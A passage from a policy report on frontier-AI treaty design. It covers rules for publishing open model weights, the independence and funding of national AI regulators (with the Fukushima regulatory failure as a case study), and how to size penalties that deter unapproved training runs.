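American export controls on model weights, which the government introduced in January 2025 and rescinded that May, exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox* reports that analysts called this a loophole. A company could have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for everyone.

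China proposed its own export controls in October 2026. According to ChinaTalk, companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that used at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. The parameter test matters most because four Chinese models already meet it. Weights already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the controls would not cover online access to models and that the consultation ran until 15 November.

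Under the proposal, exports involving open-source development could still go ahead on registration, with automatic licences, according to the commerce ministry, as quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The government would then know about a release in advance without necessarily assessing it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

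### The case for open release

Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and some of AISI's own safety research depends on them. With the weights, researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or retire a closed one. Journalists and foreign governments can test an open model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't redact what they find.

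Open weights also lower prices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, and this competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Lower prices help attackers too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading American companies regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security.

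Nobody can recall a published model, which is an advantage for countries without a frontier developer. The American export controls of June 2026 cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's closed models, but no government could have cut off their access to a model they had already downloaded. The Indian Express notes that Chinese open models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. But countries without a frontier developer still depend on others for the next model. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the Chinese proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop future releases.

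Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open models are now a greater risk than the models themselves.

### The case against

A developer can't undo a mistaken release of model weights, and the danger can grow afterwards because people keep finding better ways to use a model. Tests on the day of publication can't measure the effect of methods discovered later.

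Defenders benefit from open models, but attackers may adapt faster. Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. While companies can repair software after a cyberattack, there may be no quick defence against a new pathogen designed with a model's help.

The benefits and dangers of publishing weights vary by model. Much research and most local applications would work nearly as well with a model a year behind the frontier. Restricting publication would hurt competition more. If approval took 90 days and companies couldn't do other work in the meantime, a four-month lag behind the frontier would grow to about seven months. That delay would matter, but it seems acceptable for the few models that could do serious harm without their safeguards. It would be hard to justify for the thousands of smaller ones.

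### Four possible treaty rules

Suppose the developer of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP model described above wants to publish its weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, and the treaty's general threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Each rule would give different duties to the developer, the hosting site and anyone who later modifies the model.

| Rule | Developer | Hosting site | Later modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
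| No special treatment | Gets ordinary release approval and must monitor use | None | Covered only if it meets the general compute test |
| Exemption below a separate threshold for open models | Exempt if the threshold is 10^26, fully covered if it is 10^25 | None | Exempt until total training passes the threshold |
| Separate approval before publication | Tests the model without its safeguards and waits for a decision | Checks for approval and removes unapproved copies | Needs new approval to publish a version with greater dangerous capabilities |
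| Prohibition above a capability limit | May publish only if tests show the model is below the limit | Refuses and removes models above the limit | Must test a modified version before publishing it |

If the law doesn't treat published weights differently, the authority might approve the model because the developer promises to ban abusive customers. The developer could then publish the weights and lose the ability to ban anyone. An exemption is simple, but a threshold of 10^26 would let this developer publish without any check. A capability limit addresses the danger directly, but countries would have to agree on the tests and leave a margin for later improvements.

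The best treaty rule would combine three of these. It would exempt models below the general threshold unless an authority had designated them as dangerous, require separate approval to publish the rest, and forbid that approval above a capability limit. The developer should have to test a version trained not to refuse, since some users will run one. The developer could still offer a model above the limit as a closed service if the service passed the ordinary approval.

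Other countries should have a say before a model's weights are published, because the release affects them too. The national authority should send the test results to the treaty body and give other states 30 days to object. An objection would need technical evidence, and a panel of experts would rule on the objection, so that a government couldn't block a foreign competitor merely by complaining.

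A hosting site can't test every upload, but it can ask for an approval number when someone uploads a very large model. It can also compare the file's fingerprint with those on a list of prohibited models. Changing a single parameter would defeat that comparison, so uploaders should also have to name the model they started from. The site should be liable if it ignores a notice from the authority, but not if an uploader deceives it. EU law treats hosts of other illegal content in much the same way.

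The law should cover people who modify a model according to what they publish, however little computation they used. A hospital that adapts an approved model to read scans would need no new approval. Someone who trained an approved model on data about dangerous pathogens would have to test the result before sharing it. Removing a model's refusals would not by itself require new approval, because the authority would already have judged the model without them.

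### The American free-speech problem

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued, and a federal appeals court held in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than its expression.

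Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. But according to an article in Lawfare, language models have a strong claim to be pure speech, so a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs and its developer's choices about training data and guardrails. A court might extend that argument to the weights, which result from those choices.

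In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it an open question whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. This is prudent, because the Supreme Court has held that a treaty can't override the Bill of Rights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court, and prove its case there, and it required a judge to review the decision promptly.

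If those rules applied to weights, an American authority could not block a model's publication by missing its deadline, or make the developer prove that the model was safe. The treaty could let a country with such rules use court orders to block publication. Its authority would have to go to court within the approval period, and the weights would stay unpublished for a short, fixed period while the judge decided. The authority would still need the developer's test results, so the developer would have to hand them over before release.

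### Monitoring and incidents after release

Developers can't see how others use a model once its weights are published. A law that requires developers to monitor this use is therefore either impossible to comply with or an indirect ban on publication. The monitoring duty should move to businesses that run the model for customers, because they have the usage logs.

The developer should still have to provide a public address for reports, investigate credible ones and pass them to the authority. Its deadline for passing them on would run from when it received the report. Theft of the weights would stop being a separate kind of incident once they were public, but the developer would still have to report any theft before the planned release.

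The response to an incident also has to change because the developer can't switch off a published model. Its first notice should tell defenders which weaknesses the model exploits and how to recognise an attack. The authority could order hosting sites to remove the weights and compute operators to stop running the model. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints.

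For the largest models, hardware is one such chokepoint. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the example model takes up 1.2 terabytes, which fills the memory of 15 H100 chips. Most users would have to rent that much hardware, though a group that owned 16 chips could run the model without declaring them under the MIRI draft. Hardware becomes less of a chokepoint over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, so an order to compute operators would probably delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months.

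## An independent and adequately funded national regulator

An order to stop running a dangerous model works only if a regulator issues it and then checks that compute operators have obeyed. A country could enact every provision described so far and still enforce none of them if its regulator had too few staff to read the filings or took instructions from a minister who wanted the country's leading AI company to beat its competitors.

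A regulator can lose its independence to the companies it supervises, through money, job offers or the companies' greater knowledge. It can also lose its independence to its own government, if it belongs to a ministry whose main task is to help the industry grow. Even an independent regulator needs technical expertise, because if nobody on its staff can read a training log, it has to believe whatever the developer says. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said in PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* that national authorities need "some real experts" to understand what companies are telling them. He also said that most member states are "almost broke".

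### What existing texts require

Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to have a regulatory body with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Each party must also take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The Convention doesn't define "adequate" or "effective", and it has no rule on who may dismiss the regulator's head. Because it requires a separation of functions, not of organisations, a government can argue that two offices in one ministry comply.

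*Article 70* of the EU AI Act is more detailed about resources. National authorities must have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other subjects. Each EU country must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate, but the country makes that assessment itself.

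Article 70 also requires authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but it doesn't require regulation to be kept separate from the promotion of AI. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains that authorities must be fully independent only in certain fields, such as biometrics, law enforcement and migration. In Ireland, the enterprise minister is one of the competent authorities. Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight* adds that a planned national AI office, independent by statute, would both coordinate enforcement and drive AI adoption. Combining those roles would be hard to defend under Article 8 of the nuclear convention.

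Under the EU AI Act, national authorities don't supervise frontier models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Office, to which Article 70 does not apply.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety when it took effect in 1996. The ministry that promoted nuclear power, now called the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, also regulated commercial reactors. From 2001 it did this through the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and officials rotated between NISA and the rest of the ministry. The government maintained that the functions were separate, and in 2007 an IAEA review team considered NISA effectively independent. In 2011 a power company revealed that NISA had asked it, also in 2007, to plant favourable questions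 at a public meeting on nuclear fuel.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. NISA, the nuclear regulator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. It also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but it gave the company no specific instructions. A separate government inquiry called for an independent regulator with more expertise.

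Moving NISA out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power would not have been enough to make it independent of the industry. Japan had a second body outside the ministry, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was supposed to check the regulator's work but still relied on the industry. In the early 1990s it considered whether plants should have to withstand a long power cut. According to the parliamentary commission, the Nuclear Safety Commission asked the power companies to write the justification for not requiring this.

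In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five members with the consent of both houses of parliament, for five-year terms, and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. Its staff generally may not move back to offices that promote nuclear power. In 2014 it absorbed a technical support organisation, which brought its staff to roughly 1,000.

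The reform made it possible for the new authority to refuse approval, but it did not end the pressure to approve. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first refusal under the post-Fukushima standards. But in 2023 it had voted four to one for new rules for ageing reactors, part of a government plan to let some run for more than 60 years. Its staff had discussed the plan privately with the economy ministry beforehand.

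The Japanese case is a reason for an AI treaty to replace "effective separation" with a rule that leaves less to interpretation. The national authority should not belong to a ministry responsible for promoting AI, and that ministry should not control the authority's budget or staff.

### AI authorities in late 2026

None of the three best-known public bodies for frontier AI would clearly pass that test. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department and Britain's AISI to the science and technology department, and both departments promote AI. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which also supports a €30 billion programme of AI data centres.

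The AI Office has about 145 staff and will probably need more than 150 for supervision, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Only one of its six units handles the safety of the most powerful models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put that unit at 36 people in the summer, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* put it at 37. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) gives a later figure of about 40. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 people as additional staff, but the other figures suggest that they were the whole unit. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

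About 18 known models were above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in May 2026. The unit therefore has roughly two people per model, while METR has six people at Anthropic alone.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Representative Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent would provide $20 million a year, but he expects the agency to need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither the rest of the government nor AI companies have to listen to it.

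It also has little protection from politics. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a report that officials had realised he once worked for Anthropic. His successor left after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to White House staff. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

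According to Transformer, Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies a budget of just under $60 million, and more than three times its staff. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence. OpenAI and Anthropic each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found in their mid-2026 models, but none found by CAISI.

California divides oversight under its AI safety law, SB 53, between two offices that have many other duties. Companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general pursues penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. SB 53 sets no minimum staff or budget for either office, even though, as Singer and colleagues explain, it relies on public bodies to verify companies' claims about their own safety.

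Many EU countries have not completed the first step, designating their authorities, which was due by August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. By November, 15 months after the deadline, six countries still had no authority and ten had made only a provisional choice, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026). That leaves 11 countries that had made a final choice.

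Designating a regulator is easier than equipping it to do its job. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

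### Tests of adequacy

A treaty could replace "adequate" with conditions that outsiders can check. The figures below are one possible minimum.

| Condition | Minimum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Five-year term, removal only for misconduct or incapacity, with published reasons | The statute, and how long past heads served |
| Budget | Fixed for three years, from parliament or from fees set by law | Budget acts and accounts |
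| Staff | Enough to handle one and a half times last year's filings on time | Filings, staff numbers and missed deadlines |
| Pay | Freedom to exceed civil service scales | Specialist posts vacant for over six months |
| Compute | Guaranteed access to enough chips to run every required test twice | Contracts or an inventory |
| Conflicts of interest | No shares in covered companies, no decisions about a former employer for two years, a one-year wait before joining a covered company | Published declarations and job moves |
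| Power to act | Can inspect, refuse, halt and publish without a minister's consent | The statute, and any ministerial instructions |

The number of staff per covered developer is easy to compare between countries, but a developer that releases ten models a year creates more work for the regulator than one that releases a single model. Suppose evaluating one model takes six people two months. Eighteen models a year would then occupy 18 full-time evaluators, about half the EU's safety unit, leaving the other half for all other work, such as visiting data centres and reading incident reports. If the number of models doubled, evaluations would occupy almost the whole unit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff for 94 power reactors in 2024, or about 30 per reactor, though some of them worked on other uses of nuclear material.

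Compute for testing is more affordable than it may seem, because an authority doesn't have to train frontier models. CAISI's whole budget would rent only about 570 H100 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour. But AISI's long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 per attempt with a closed model, so a thousand attempts would cost $85,000. Re-running parts of a company's training would cost more, but the authority could use the developer's own chips under supervision.

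Salaries are harder to fix. EU pay scales have slowed hiring at the AI Office, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". These would bring in people with current knowledge, but an official who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

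A ban on hiring from industry would exclude many of the best candidates. Three people who wrote or advised on Singer and colleagues' report on California's law have since moved to new jobs, one at the state's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. It would be better to bar staff temporarily from decisions about a former employer. Publishing that rule would also make it harder to dismiss someone like Burns for a job he had openly held.

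### Countries with data centres but few experts

Suppose a country of a million people hosts a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and has no AI developer. Its regulator needs officials who can check serial numbers, read customer records, obtain a warrant and order the operator to stop, at any hour. It can leave testing models for deception to the developer's home authority. Five or six people might be enough if they could call on outside experts.

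Some small countries already share regulators. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority oversees aviation safety for six independent states, none of which could easily employ a full set of inspectors. For a shared AI regulator, each member's statute would have to recognise the regulator's decisions, so that an operator couldn't challenge an order on the grounds that a foreign body issued it. The regulator should also have at least one officer in each member country that has a data centre above the reporting threshold.

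Delegating to another state is simpler. Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation lets the country where an aircraft is registered transfer certain safety duties to the country where its operator is based. An AI treaty could allow the same for model evaluations and audits of training logs. The country hosting the chips should keep the power to shut them down, because the other government may favour its own developer.

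Regulators can also use outside experts to fill gaps. National authorities in the EU can ask a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for help, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. LaForge and Orr, in the commentary that PYMNTS summarizes, suggest that middle powers pool money for safety institutes and share testing facilities.

Fees could pay for much of the regulator's work. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 fully rented chips bring in about $1.75 billion a year, and a levy of 0.5 percent would raise almost $9 million, nearly as much as CAISI's budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. But a regulator that depends on a single data centre would lose its income if the operator left, so it might hesitate to shut down a customer's training run. The levy should therefore go into a fund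 shared by several countries, with a reserve large enough to cover a year's costs.

### Democratic control and national security

An authority that no minister can overrule could halt one of a country's largest industries, and voters could not remove the people responsible. Elected politicians should therefore decide how much risk the country accepts and set the thresholds in law. Parliament can confirm the authority's members and question them every year, and companies can appeal to the courts. A minister could still issue published, written instructions on general policy, but should have no say over a particular company's application.

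The United States may be unable to promise the dismissal rule in the table. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president. In 2025 it let President Trump remove members of several commissions while their cases continued. The treaty could allow a country in this position to offer other safeguards instead, such as a fixed budget and a duty to publish every test result within 30 days, with only dangerous details removed. A president who dismissed the head of the authority could not then easily hide what its staff had found.

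National security is the strongest argument for keeping the authority close to government. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department to defend moving CAISI's leaders. AISI has benefited from close links to government through its chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister, and its interim director, who came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An authority without access to intelligence reports might approve a model without knowing that a foreign service had stolen an earlier version.

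The authority can employ staff with security clearances and receive intelligence without taking orders from the agencies that supply it. If a security emergency requires ministers to intervene, they should be able to stop a model that the authority has approved, but never to release one that it has refused. Ministers could misuse the power to stop a model against a company that has fallen out with the government, so the order should lapse after 30 days unless the authority or a court confirms it.

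## Penalties that deter

Even an independent regulator can't deter a company from an unapproved training run if the run earns more than the fine. Many international rules let each country set the size of the fine and require only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", a phrase that comes from a dispute over maize.

### A formula from a customs fraud

In May 1986 a company shipped Yugoslav maize from Greece to Belgium with papers that described it as Greek. The importer should have paid a European levy equal to the difference between a fixed threshold price and the price of the imported grain (Tesauro, 1989, *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro*). The European Commission asked Greece to recover the money and prosecute those responsible, including officials it suspected of helping. The Commission then sued Greece in the EU's Court of Justice for failing to act, and Greece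 didn't file a defence.

European law set no penalty for the fraud in *Commission v Greece* (1989). The Court held that states could choose their own penalties, but these had to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. States also had to punish breaches of European law under similar conditions to comparable breaches of national law, and their authorities had to pursue such cases as diligently as domestic ones.

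The second condition, that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", has been adopted most widely. The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) applies it to criminal penalties, and Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes that the AI Act applies it to national penalties. Cafaggi and Iamiceli (2017) point out that European and national courts have largely shaped what the three words mean.

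A penalty is effective if the authorities can impose it in practice. In 2002 Italy reduced its penalties for false accounting and shortened the time limits for prosecution, while its prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, was on trial for that offence. Advocate General Kokott, advising the Court of Justice of the EU, argued that time limits must not mean that a penalty never, or hardly ever, applies, according to the Court's press release. But the Court held that a directive can't by itself increase criminal liability, so the accused kept the benefit of the more lenient law. Judges would probably be just as unwilling to use an AI treaty to add a penalty that the national statute lacks.

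To be dissuasive, a penalty must leave the offender worse off than if it had obeyed. French law denied contractual interest to lenders that had not checked whether the borrower could repay, but still let them charge interest at an increased statutory rate. Damjan and Lutman report in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* that the European Court of Justice found this penalty was not genuinely dissuasive if the statutory interest made up for the lost contractual interest. Open Society Justice Initiative reports in *European Court of Justice Faults Response to Football Tycoon's Anti-Gay Remarks* that, in a Romanian case about a football club and anti-gay remarks, the Court doubted that a written warning was enough, even with wide publicity.

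Proportionality limits how severe penalties can be. In a second Greek case, *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic v Greece* (1992), which concerned travellers who broke the rules on temporary imports, the Court said that penalties must not go beyond what is strictly necessary. The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) also objected to a Bulgarian law that set a minimum of five years in prison for trade mark offences, because judges had too little room to reduce the sentence in minor cases.

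### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will obey if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the law:

probability × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer expects to gain $200 million from an unapproved training run and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. To deter the developer, the penalty must exceed $800 million ($200 million ÷ 0.25). A fine equal to the gain would not be enough, because its expected cost to the developer would be only $50 million.

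If the state also confiscates the $200 million gain when the authority catches the developer, the fine can be smaller, but it must still exceed $600 million.

A penalty can be smaller and still deter violations if they are more likely to be detected. In the earlier example of 200 employees who know about a forbidden run, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent if the law protects them and 18 percent if they fear dismissal. Assuming that a report always leads to a fine, the penalty has to exceed about $230 million with legal protection and $1.1 billion without it. Legislators who dislike very large fines therefore have a good reason to support whistleblower protection.

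The calculation is rough because neither the company nor the legislature knows the probability or the gain precisely. Delay also weakens a penalty. A company that expects to pay in five years can invest the money in the meantime, and its current managers may have left by then.

### Maximum fines in current laws

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. California, New York and Illinois use fixed sums instead. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, although the legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

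The table applies these maximums to a company with $50 billion in annual turnover. The last column shows the gain at which the maximum fine stops deterring a company that has a one-in-four chance of paying it.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this company | Gain it can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million | $3.5 billion | $875 million |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.5 billion | $375 million |
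| New York, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | $750,000 |
| California, and New York for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 |

The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 1,500 times California's. It could deter the $200 million training run, but only if the Commission imposed most of it, since half the maximum would be $750 million, just short of the $800 million needed. The 7 percent rate described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* covers practices that the AI Act bans outright. A training run that a treaty forbids is closer to those practices than to an ordinary breach of a developer's duties, so the higher rate would be a better starting point.

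The American penalties may deter a company from filing an incident report late, since it gains little from the delay, but they could hardly deter it from skipping a safety measure that costs tens of millions of dollars. Prosecutors could seek more by alleging many violations, but in California they would need to prove 800 to reach $800 million.

In *Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde v M. GmbH* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how to count violations. An Austrian food retailer had allegedly demanded improper payments from suppliers in 16 cases. Austrian law treated simultaneous demands with a single purpose as one infringement and capped the fine at €500,000. The judges accepted such a cap only if the national court could still set an effective, proportionate and dissuasive fine. The Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *Unfair trading practices* explains that this may be impossible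 where the cap is much lower than the retailer's likely gain. California's cap would probably fail the same test for the $200 million run.

Fines based on a percentage of turnover also work poorly for companies with little or no revenue. A new laboratory with billions in capital and no sales would face at most €15 million under Article 101, although renting the chips for the 47-day Canadian run described earlier would cost about $112 million. Article 99 caps fines for start-ups and other small companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, which, taken literally, means a start-up with no turnover could not be fined at all. A treaty should add a third measure, such as three times the cost of the training run, and apply whichever of the three is highest.

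The percentage must also apply to the turnover of the whole corporate group. According to Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act*, Article 101 uses worldwide group turnover, so a developer can't reduce its maximum fine by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. EU data protection law has the same rule, but Noerr's *ECJ decides on upper limit for fines for data protection violations* notes that the fine is addressed to the company that committed the offence. If that company has few assets, the authority may not be able to collect. An AI statute should therefore also make the parent company liable for the fine.

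The fine for hiding evidence must be as large as the fine for the violation it conceals. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine is 1 percent of turnover for misleading an authority but 3 percent for breaching many other duties, so a company that has breached one of those duties might save money by lying about it. Article 101 avoids this by setting the same 3 percent maximum for a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses the Commission access to its model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

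### Three ways to write the duty

A treaty can repeat the open formula and leave the rest to national parliaments. This is easy to agree on, and it works acceptably in the EU because the Court of Justice can reject a weak penalty. A frontier AI treaty would probably have no such court, and a government that capped penalties at $1 million could insist that the cap was dissuasive.

A second technique ties the penalty to one that the country already has. Under Article 3 of the OECD convention, the penalties for bribing a foreign official must be comparable to those for bribing one of the country's own. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) describe the aim as "functional equivalence" without uniformity. Other states can check this by reading two sections of the same criminal code. A comparison is harder to choose for AI because few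 countries have an offence that resembles unapproved training, and a country could choose a mild one, such as operating a factory without a permit. The treaty would have to name the comparison, perhaps the unlicensed handling of nuclear material, though AI penalties would still be weak in countries with weak nuclear penalties.

The third technique sets a minimum for the maximum fine. Under the EU's 2024 directive on environmental crime, the maximum fine for companies that commit the most serious offences must be at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Judges can still impose less in a minor case, which avoids the problem with Bulgaria's five-year minimum. But each country may choose between the percentage and the fixed sum. For the company with $50 billion in turnover, 5 percent is $2.5 billion, so a country that chose €40 million would be far more lenient. An AI treaty should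 require the maximum fine to be at least the higher of the two.

Article IX of the MIRI draft, which covers only Restricted Research, uses a version of the open formula and specifies no fine or prison term. One country could punish banned research with a small fine and another with 20 years in prison, and both could claim to have complied. Scher and colleagues do comment that the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and imprisonment for leaking nuclear secrets in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that parties could explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

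The third technique is best for fines because outsiders can check a number without debating what "dissuasive" means. The open formula is still useful alongside it, to guide judges in deciding how much of the maximum fine to impose.

### Measures other than fines

Article 3 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires states to be able to confiscate the bribe and the proceeds of bribery, or to impose a fine of similar effect. The main proceeds of an illegal training run are the model's weights. American regulators have already ordered companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly collected data. An AI statute should let the authority seal the weights while the case continues and order their destruction afterwards. The order must also cover models the company distilled from the illegal one, or the company could keep much of what it gained.

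Money already earned from the model is harder to calculate. Germany's competition authority had the same difficulty with cartels and never used its power to take their profits, according to Mondaq. Since 2023 the law has presumed that a violation brought in at least 1 percent of German turnover from the products concerned. The authority can take profits of up to 10 percent of a company's total turnover, on top of a fine of up to another 10 percent. Chambers' *Dawn of disgorgement* reports that the authority first used the reformed power against Amazon. With a similar presumption, an AI authority would not have to prove how much a company earned from a model.

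Suspending a licence can hurt a company more than a fine. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted both a fine and a 15-day licence suspension for an Italian tobacconist who had sold cigarettes to a minor, even for a first offence. For a developer with 50,000 chips, 15 idle days would cost $36 million at $2 per chip-hour, and its competitors would keep working. The suspension should cover frontier training but not necessarily the services that hospitals and other customers already use.

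An authority can also cut off a company's access to chips by ordering compute operators to stop serving it. The MIRI draft goes further and requires chips to be powered off whenever the treaty body can't verify that nobody is using them for prohibited work. This rule is a precaution rather than a punishment, since it requires no proof of a violation.

The OECD commentaries list further measures against companies, including exclusion from public contracts, supervision by a court and compulsory winding-up. Exclusion from contracts could matter to developers that sell to governments. Winding-up would be a last resort, and the court would first have to secure the developer's model weights so that creditors could not sell them to the highest bidder.

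Some penalties must apply to individuals, because shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine on the company. British courts can disqualify a person from running companies for up to 15 years. The OECD's anti-bribery convention requires prison terms long enough to allow extradition and legal assistance between countries. An AI statute should reserve prison for people who knowingly order a forbidden run, falsify a declaration or destroy evidence. If it also threatened to jail every engineer who had worked on the run, the people best placed to report it would have a reason to keep quiet.

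It is difficult to prove what the chief executive of a large company knew. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly solves this for American financial reports by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify them personally. Wilfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison. A named executive could certify each training declaration in the same way.

### Companies that criminal law cannot reach

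In some countries, including Germany, only people can commit crimes, not companies. The OECD's anti-bribery convention allows this, provided that companies face effective, proportionate and dissuasive non-criminal penalties, including fines. It also obliges countries to assist each other in non-criminal proceedings against companies. An AI treaty could likewise accept non-criminal penalties, specifying the size of the fine but letting each country decide which kind of court imposes it.

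### Two countries punishing the same run

If a Canadian company trains a forbidden model on chips in Ireland, both countries may want to punish the company. Most protections against double punishment apply only within one country, so it could be punished twice. It could also be punished too lightly, if Canada quickly imposes a token fine and then insists that the matter is closed.

The OECD convention requires countries with jurisdiction over the same crime to consult each other if one of them asks. Its later recommendation advises them to coordinate so that nobody is prosecuted twice for the same crime, according to anticor.world's *Liability for passive bribery, waiver of compliance defence and pretrial resolutions*. Such coordination can work, as when Airbus settled bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States on the same day in January 2020, for about €3.6 billion in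 total. For AI, one country could lead the case while the others deducted from their own fines what the company had already paid. A $10 million fine at home would then reduce an $800 million fine abroad to $790 million rather than block it.

### When the prize is larger than any fine

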